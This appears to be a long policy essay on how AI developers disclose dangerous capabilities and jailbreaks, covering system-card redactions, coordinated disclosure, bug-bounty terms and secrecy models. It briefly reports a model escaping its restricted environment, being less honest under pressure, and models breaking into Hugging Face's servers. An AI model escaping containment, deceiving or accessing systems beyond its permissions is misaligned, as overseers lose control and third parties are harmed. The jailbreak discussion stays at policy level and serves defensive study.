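On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released a model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only vetted users can get it. The accompanying report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), is more than 200 pages long.

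The card discloses Anthropic's overall verdict. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic calls these two levels of capability CB-1 and CB-2.

In one of the tests behind the CB-2 judgement, the model has to analyse and design RNA sequences. Anthropic disclosed that the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a limit of one million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The human participants had at most two to three hours for the same task.

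An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, used these figures to question the comparison. One million tokens cost about $50, and the reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard tasks when they can use more tokens, so a higher token limit might have raised the score. The reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with the limit or explain why it chose this limit.

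The reviewers also noted that the CB-2 judgement rested mostly on the opinions of human experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Outside groups had tested a near-final version for other risks, but Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2.

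The missing information would not obviously help an attacker. A graph of scores against computing budgets contains no biological information, and the Frontier Model Forum's guidance would have allowed Anthropic to publish how much effort went into elicitation. Anthropic may have left this out to save time or because it never ran the extra tests, and both reasons are more likely than safety.

The thresholds can also change. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might meet the old threshold but not the new one. It may have had good reasons for the change, and at least it made the new wording public. But a reader who saw only that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold would not know that the threshold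 had changed.

### Unpublished methods and restricted models

Companies say much less about how they make their models more capable. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The Mythos 5.1 card describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In 2019, OpenAI did disclose the size of GPT-2.

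This secrecy has been growing for years. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reported that Anthropic rarely published work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up AI progress. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had suggested that the field's culture of open publication might need to end. Wasil and colleagues favoured stricter policies because indiscriminate publication helps careless developers more than careful ones. They proposed that companies set up review boards for risky papers and store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps would record who made each finding first, as Szilard had wanted submission dates to do for physicists. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, even harmless ones.

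Anthropic has disclosed more about what its Mythos models can do than about how it trains them. It announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, with a 244-page report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such a report without also putting the model on sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it only to a group of organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws first. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

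Anthropic said it hoped to give everyone Mythos-level abilities once it had strong enough safeguards. About two months later it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. The safeguards also blocked some harmless requests from ordinary users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in recent testing Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. That is a good reason to give defenders a head start, since attackers with a similar model could exploit a newly announced flaw before most people had installed the fix.

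The vetted group has grown. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Project Glasswing expanded to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and that later programmes let security teams and life scientists apply for access. Anthropic has not had full control over who gets access. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

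This arrangement solves a problem that the bird-flu reviewers could not. They found no workable way to give dangerous details only to the people who needed them. Anthropic can let a hospital's security team use Mythos without handing over the model, and can end that access later, whereas a virologist who has read a method can't be made to forget it. But small organisations may struggle to pass the vetting, and Anthropic decides who counts as a defender.

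A developer of open-weight models cannot do any of this once people have downloaded the model. It can, however, leave dangerous material out of the data before training, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may want to disclose such exclusions publicly, for example if they leave out virology. Filtering the data may do less to limit cyberattacks, because much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general skill with code, which a developer could not remove without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

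### Telling defenders first

Project Glasswing put part of a two-year-old proposal into practice. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standing system for warning the people who would have to deal with a dangerous new AI ability. The idea came from software security, where researchers usually tell a vendor about a flaw before they tell the public.

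Under the proposal, any developer, government tester or independent researcher who discovers such an ability reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to groups of "defender" agencies, each responsible for a particular kind of risk. Defenders then get as much time as possible to respond before the public finds out. In one hypothetical case, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

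O'Brien and colleagues identified several obstacles to reporting. Nobody had agreed on which abilities were dangerous enough to report, and a vague rule could produce too many reports or too few. Companies that feared liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might stay silent because they doubted that the law would protect them. No agency was clearly in charge of newer risks, such as models that deceive their users.

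The scheme would work best where defenders can act on a warning, as when they patch a software flaw. No patch exists for a model that writes very persuasive propaganda, so a private warning about one might achieve little beyond delaying public debate. A government coordinator might also have conflicting interests. An intelligence agency that learned of a new way to break into foreign computers could prefer that nobody fix the weakness. Cryptographers had the same worry about the NSA.

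Nothing like the full proposed system seems to exist. The proposal built on a reporting requirement in an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some parts of the system have appeared separately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also took their encryption findings to the US government first, much as the proposal recommends, but they had no standing procedure to follow. An independent researcher who made a similar discovery would have had no obvious office to contact.

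### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies some reason to make their commitments vague.

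The law allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. So the public should at least learn that something is missing and roughly why. But the duty applies only to the documents the law requires, not to evidence that a company never put into them.

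The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce such risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

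In California the public gets an explanation of each redaction, but has no assurance that an official has compared the published text with the original. In Europe a regulator gets the unredacted framework, though a member of the public who reads a summary may not know what it leaves out. A law that required both public explanations and an unredacted copy for the regulator would be better, and it would add little work for a company that already complies in both places.

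Both systems also rely increasingly on outside checks. The EU code requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

### Is it safety or a trade secret?

Readers can't tell from a redaction what motivated it, and the motives are often mixed. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited how far customers could use the model to develop frontier AI systems, and at first hid these limits from users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses the decision. Slowing reckless AI development is a safety goal, but the limits also hamper Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic later revised the safeguards.

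Outsiders can get some idea of whether safety justifies withholding a detail. The simplest way is to ask what an attacker could do with it. An attacker could do harm with a virus's genetic sequence, but not with the number of experts who took part in a test. Outsiders can also look at what other companies publish. If competitors have safely disclosed the same information, safety is a weak reason for withholding it.

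The Mythos 5.1 card also includes findings that embarrass Anthropic, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic censors its cards mainly to protect its reputation. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester had seen it break out of its restricted environment. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But a company could be candid about small problems to make readers trust it about large ones. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen and the drug company Merck. Both had published reassuring evidence, while Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years.

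An outsider couldn't work out from these clues what a particular redaction hides, so someone independent has to see the original. Charnock and colleagues propose evaluators who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The company could redact sensitive information from their reports, but only on narrow grounds and not because a finding was unfavourable. The evaluators would also tell readers whether a redaction was *material*, meaning that it affected the report's conclusions. Readers would then know to trust the conclusions less if a missing passage was material, even without knowing what it said.

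Such arrangements are new and still small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators, but Reuters reported that both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators publish. How much evaluators can disclose will depend largely on who decides which redactions are narrow enough.

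### A signed decision with an end date

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a procedure that would make each decision to withhold information easier to challenge. The procedure is meant for AI safety research, but a company could also use it for a capability finding.

A committee would decide on each restriction. At a minimum it would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert on the subject. For research that a company relies on to justify releasing a model, a permanent body would take over and keep minutes. The members would have to complete and sign a form with five parts:

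1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the harm is and how bad it would be
3. whether redaction, or access for vetted people only, would reduce the risk
4. how far to restrict the material, on a scale from full publication to delayed release
5. a date or condition for reconsidering

If any part was missing, the committee would have grounds to refuse the restriction. This reverses the Frontier Model Forum's default, under which information stays private until someone is confident it is safe to share. It also makes false excuses harder to sustain, because a company that wanted to protect a trade secret would have to invent a plausible attacker and get named people to sign the claim.

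The committee would then add an entry to a public log, giving the type of material withheld, the level of restriction, the review date and the members' names. Anyone could object that a restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough or that the review date had passed. A new committee would hear the objection, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

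The committee procedure is untested, although the paper includes a trial of its scoring system for research papers, in which the scores were fairly consistent. The procedure also gives the lead researcher a seat on the committee, although that person may have the most to gain from either publishing or hiding the work. Signing by name should make members more careful but might also make them too cautious, since a member who approves a dangerous publication will probably get more blame than one who keeps a harmless paper secret.

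The public log is a bigger problem because an entry can itself reveal a dangerous idea. The paper argues that publishing a restriction's existence and basic rationale does not defeat the restriction, but that is true only when the danger lies in the details, such as the exact prompts used in a test. If Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly logged in the summer of 2026 that they were withholding attacks on widely used encryption, they would have told every intelligence service where to look. An outside body would have to keep entries like that confidential until a fixed publication date.

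## Should jailbreaks be disclosed the way software flaws are?

In software security, coordinated disclosure means that a researcher who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after a delay agreed in advance. Most of this procedure would suit jailbreaks too, except for publishing the details, because a developer may never fully fix a jailbreak and the people it endangers may not use the model.

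### How coordinated disclosure works

A typical case has five steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The company acknowledges the report and checks how serious the flaw is.
3. The researcher agrees to keep quiet until a deadline, usually a few months away.
4. The company writes a fix and sends it to users.
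5. The researcher or the company publishes an account of the flaw that credits the researcher.

When several companies' products share a flaw, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University works with all the affected companies on fixes before anyone publishes it. The center has handled such cases since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

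Without a publication deadline, a company could leave a reported flaw unfixed, because fixing it costs money and a secret flaw does no harm to the company's reputation. With a deadline, customers will hear about the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it, so the company has a reason to hurry. Companies accept this arrangement because the researcher also makes a concession by delaying publication.

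Companies seem to time their fixes to the deadline. The Zero Day Initiative passes flaws on to software makers with a 120-day deadline. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, sampled 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. Among flaws that companies fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but from only 28 cases. The review also found that most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed. A deadline can't help much when a company receives more reports than it can handle, and AI tools are making bulk reports easier to produce.

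### How jailbreaks differ

A software patch usually removes the flaw. Developers can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or filtering its inputs and outputs, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Stricter filters also block more harmless requests.

Google has said that it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks partly because they are hard to fix. AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, because a developer may be able to block a reported technique quickly while the weakness behind it remains. A deadline is reasonable for blocking the technique.

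A software flaw mainly endangers the software's users, who can install a patch or stop using the program. But a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a cyberattack or a weapon endangers people who may never have heard of the model and can't protect themselves with an update. If a researcher published a working jailbreak to punish a slow developer, those people would suffer much of the harm.

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy, describes the broadest jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The researcher has to find and notify each company separately.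 If only one company hears about the jailbreak, its fix leaves the other companies' customers exposed.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, however long disclosure is delayed. A private warning may still help companies that host the model, since they can add their own filters, and it may help the developer train the next version.

If a model produces sexual images of children, researchers may commit a crime by possessing the images or submitting them as evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems include instructions for this case.

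*Position* (2024) argues that, because of differences like these, adapting existing disclosure processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". That seems too pessimistic, because a developer can acknowledge a report, assess it and reply by a certain date even without a complete fix.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that the nonprofit evaluator Transluce adopted in August 2026 shows how the process might change. Transluce treats the most serious jailbreaks, including *universal* ones that work for a wide range of harmful requests, as security flaws. It generally warns the developer first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer delay. It may also warn other developers whose models could be affected.

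Transluce decides case by case how to handle most other bad behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation. It may publish these findings without warning the developer, because they can help people choose a safer product and are little use to attackers. For open-weight models and others that nobody can patch, it may withhold dangerous details altogether.

Under the definition in Transluce's policy, a security flaw must have a specific, feasible fix, which a universal jailbreak may not have. The definition fits such jailbreaks better if "fix" means blocking the reported technique.

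### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Amazon engineers gave the Commerce Department a report on June 12, and within hours Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline worldwide. The government had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

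Anthropic then tested the finding on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, which suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

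By the time the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter is less secure than a typical software patch. If a filter stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and a company can also watch for people who keep trying. But the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

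Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic proposes to rate each jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it, and how easily they can find out about it.

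Under this scale, publicity can raise or lower a jailbreak's rating. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest rating, much as the public-domain exception lets editors print what is already widely known. But if the jailbreak technique is public, it gets the maximum score for ease of discovery, while one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero. A researcher who posts a serious jailbreak online can therefore raise its rating. The scale is still a draft, and the companies writing it would be rating flaws in their own products, but outsiders can at least see the criteria.

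### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 AI companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had.

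OpenAI (2026) pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards, twice what it offered in April. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The non-disclosure terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered every prompt, response, finding and communication. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks likewise bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, "even resolved ones".

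These agreements remove the deadline and much of the pressure it puts on the company. They also replace voluntary restraint with a contract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Both have an interest in better terms, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. But their objection seems right, because a company can gain time for a fix without permanent silence.

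After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic offered better terms through a programme for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can join without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. However, the programme covers only Fable 5 and doesn't pay.

Money also affects what researchers look for. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top reward in its general bug bounty, reserved for exceptional findings, to $172,000 (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. The security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in contest prizes for jailbreaks of leading companies' models (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with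 a new bug bounty program* offered researchers rewards for attacking filters that the company had not yet deployed.

Researchers also need a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to sue them or close their accounts. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbours may not clearly cover it. An older Anthropic programme, now closed, had a general safe harbour on the reporting platform HackerOne, but the separate entry for AI was blank, so a cautious researcher could hardly rely on it.

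Transluce's policy gives developers a reason to offer researchers safe harbour. Transluce may withhold advance notice from a company that doesn't offer it or that has a record of retaliating against researchers. That company might then learn about a flaw when everyone else does.

### A shared reporting system

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute supported adapting software disclosure to AI safeguards. They recommended that companies deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, define what counts as a success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* also lists questions they left open, including how companies should handle attacks that work on several models and how public the programmes should be.

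Longpre and colleagues had proposed a shared system that year and consulted 49 experts about its design between June and August. The result, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher send one form to several developers, security agencies and public databases. Only six answers are required. Existing forms range from 7 fields to 53, and hardly any include a question about whether the researcher has already published the flaw, which recipients said they need to know. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, because a large collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

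In July 2026, researchers released FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center. It solves the problem of knowing where to send a report, but it can't make a developer respond. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would check who is submitting a report, judge how serious the jailbreak is, and tell all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for fixing the problem, it would help the researcher publish and pay them a company-funded reward. This is close to what CERT does for software. Developers would have to let an outsider judge their safeguards. They may resist this if they fear lawsuits, because a record of known risks could help someone suing them for negligence.

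### What the MLCommons benchmark publishes

A benchmark raises a slightly different disclosure problem because it compares many models instead of reporting one flaw. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight open-weight models with known kinds of jailbreak, and the average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, publishes each model's overall grade and how much its safety fell under attack. For each type of harm, such as weapons or hate, it publishes only the combined result for all eight models, so readers can't look up which model would be easiest to misuse for a particular purpose.

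MLCommons also publishes how it graded responses and how often its automated grader was wrong. It reserves the prompts, code, names of specific attacks and full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, a member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks, which is a useful check but not a fully independent one.

The MLCommons consortium assumed that it could never take back anything it published, and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. It expects never to publish individual models' results on weapons. It plans to release their results on child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. For now it withholds every model's results by type of harm, because the grader makes too many errors and there were only 24 starting prompts for each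 type. Readers can tell whether results were withheld for safety or for accuracy, which few AI companies' reports make clear.

### How quickly do developers fix jailbreaks?

There are no figures for jailbreaks comparable to the Zero Day Initiative's figures for software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say policymakers and the public still can't see how quickly companies respond, and they want a clearinghouse to publish how long fixes take for each model. Until then, there are only individual cases, which people are more likely to hear about when something has gone wrong.

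In the Fable 5 case, the controls were lifted eighteen days after the government's order. This was probably much faster than usual, because Anthropic had two of its newest models offline and was working closely with the government.

At the other extreme, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. By his account, he received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but a researcher who gets no further response can't know whether it is safe to publish.

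In a more recent complaint, one researcher alleges that jailbreaks he described in July with colleagues from CERT still work and that Anthropic doesn't answer his emails, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December 5.

There is better evidence that known techniques remain useful to attackers. The MLCommons attacks all came from existing research and reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Neither study followed a particular jailbreak from report to fix, but both suggest that publishing a technique doesn't reliably make developers defend against it, although some models resisted attacks much better than others.

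A developer could publish the date of each report, the date of the fix and the result of a later retest without revealing how the jailbreak worked. If a jailbreak hasn't been fixed, it might be safer to count it only in a total.

### Should anyone publish a working jailbreak?

Open publication has helped defenders. MLCommons could build its benchmark partly because researchers had published their attacks. Another benchmark, JailbreakBench, requires researchers to release their attacks so that others can repeat the results. Developers often announce that their models withstood outside testing, and such claims are hard to dispute without published evidence.

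A published, working jailbreak reduces the time and skill an attacker needs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack planning. Publishing prompts also makes tests like the MLCommons benchmark less reliable, because developers can train on the prompts.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a reasonable compromise in which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful responses confidential, but could describe their findings in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. The deadline would still pressure a slow developer, because its customers would learn that it had left a serious weakness open. Readers would have to take more on trust, so someone independent would need to confirm the result. A general description might also give ideas to a skilled attacker,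 who could probably find a jailbreak anyway.

Permanent secrecy isn't a realistic alternative, because researchers don't have to sign a company's confidentiality agreement. Many who find jailbreaks already post them on X instead.

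## How long could an AI finding be kept back?

A capability finding that only two or three companies hold should be easier to keep quiet than a jailbreak, which anyone can find and post. Even so, it will probably stay secret for months rather than years, because someone who knows about it may leak or publish it, or another laboratory may find the same thing. These chances add up quickly, although nobody has good figures for them.

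### If every holder is 99% reliable

Suppose n people know a secret and each has a probability q of keeping it for a year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep it is q^n. When q is 99%, that chance is 82% for 20 people and 37% for 100.

Extra time lowers the chance of keeping a secret, just as extra holders do. Twenty holders who are each 99% reliable in any one year have only a 37% chance of keeping a secret for five years, because there are 100 opportunities to fail (20 holders times five years). An AI company's holders are all the employees with access, so keeping that group small helps a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptography findings. They have also tightened security around their most capable models, since someone who stole a model might be able to use it to find the weaknesses again.

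Real holders are not independent. They work for the same managers, read the same news and fear the same laws, which often makes a secret safer than the formula suggests. If each of 100 holders is 99.9% reliable in nine years out of ten, and a scandal cuts everyone's reliability to about 91% in the tenth, the average is still 99%. But the secret now has an 81% chance of surviving a randomly chosen year, because the failures are concentrated in the bad year, when it has almost no chance. One holder's decision can also change everyone else's, as it did when the *Daily Express* and its rivals ran the cable-vetting story in 1967.

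An average can also hide one unreliable holder. If 99 people never talk and one has an even chance of talking, their average reliability is 99.5%. The formula then gives a 61% chance that the secret is kept, but the true chance is 50%.

News of a finding can leak without its details. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours before Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Some people who had heard only that something was coming claimed on social media that AI had broken RSA, which was false. A cryptographer who had seen a result called it "very significant" but said it did not concern RSA. The papers are unrelated to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding, and there is no sign that details of those have leaked.

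### The most optimistic holder decides

A secret can also get out because one holder believes that publishing it would do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when each member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if every member wants what is best for the world. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

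*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), sets out the model. Each holder of a finding estimates the value of publishing it and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors and are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose that publication would be harmful, with a value of −1, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each holder then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would help. The chance that at least one holder makes this mistake is about 50% with four holders and 97% with 20.

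The average of the estimates may be accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest one. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They argued that the benefits of weakening nuclear secrecy would outweigh the harm of helping other countries build the bomb. Joliot's refusal in 1939 also fits the model.

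The most obvious remedy is for holders to share their evidence and talk. That is difficult when the evidence is itself the dangerous information, and rival laboratories may not know they hold the same finding. A holder who can't consult the others can still be more cautious by asking whether publication would look worthwhile if everyone else thought it harmful. In one version of the model, a holder should publish only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 when there are two holders, and above 1 when there are four, though few real decisions come with such numbers.

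Bostrom and colleagues' other remedy is to defer to a group or an institution, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A holder may still believe that publication is right but leaves the decision to others. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because there would be one chance of a mistake instead of many. A majority vote is better still. With five holders and the same assumptions as before, it leads to a harmful publication 3% of the time, compared with 58% when each holder acts alone.

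Deference works only if the people who want to publish accept the group's decision. Bostrom and colleagues cite scientific journals' screening of risky papers, but a rejected author could publish elsewhere.

A group can also be too secretive. If every member must agree before the group publishes anything, the most pessimistic member decides, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth of Baldr, who had to stay in the underworld because one giantess refused to weep for him.

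The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. One reason may be that their model assumes unbiased errors and good intentions. AI companies might all lean towards secrecy to protect their methods, and a vote among them would then confirm that bias, so the group's membership matters at least as much as its voting rule.

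### Rediscovery

Even complete secrecy does little good once someone else makes the same finding. If other groups would rediscover a finding at a constant rate, after three months on average, the chance that nobody else has it after t months is e^(−t/3), which is 37% after three months and 14% after six. The three-month average is an illustrative assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

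| Average time to rediscovery | Still exclusive after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 6 months | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 12 months | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 36 months | 92% | 85% | 72% |

Leaks reduce these chances further. If the holders have an 82% chance of keeping quiet for six months and the average time to rediscovery is three months, the finding has an 11% chance of staying exclusive that long. Most of the risk in this example comes from rediscovery, so preventing every leak would help very little.

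The average time to rediscovery also shrinks as more groups join the search. If one group would take a year on average to rediscover a finding, the first of four independent groups would do so in about three months.

If the rate is constant, a secret that has lasted six months is no more likely to fail in the next month than it was in the first. For AI findings, the rate probably rises over time, because models improve and searching takes less effort. It may also jump when the holders reveal that there is something to find.

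When a second careful laboratory rediscovers a finding, the main effect is that more people have to stay silent. Rediscovery is dangerous when it is made by someone who would misuse the finding or publish it carelessly, and that may happen much later than the first rediscovery.

### Open-weight models are a poor clock

The best-measured evidence on how fast AI capabilities spread is the lag between closed and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since the first publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

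The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry calculated a lag of six to seven months using the Chinese model GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also varies with the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten on private ones.

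These lags don't measure how long it would take to rediscover a particular finding. A score summarises performance on many tasks, and two models with the same score may not be equally good at finding a flaw in a particular cipher. Even a capable model will find the flaw only if someone directs it to the problem and pays for the search.

The lag is also measured from the date a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptography findings with unreleased models, so an open-weight model of equal ability could be much more than three months away. But a rival could make the same finding at any time with its own unreleased model, and a measure based on public releases would not account for that.

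The lag is more useful for estimating how long a company can keep a general ability, such as hacking, behind its own safeguards. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that Western cybersecurity agencies were right to think they could no longer confine such abilities to well-meaning users. He is probably right about the long run, but six months is long enough to fix many software flaws.

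### A test of reinvention

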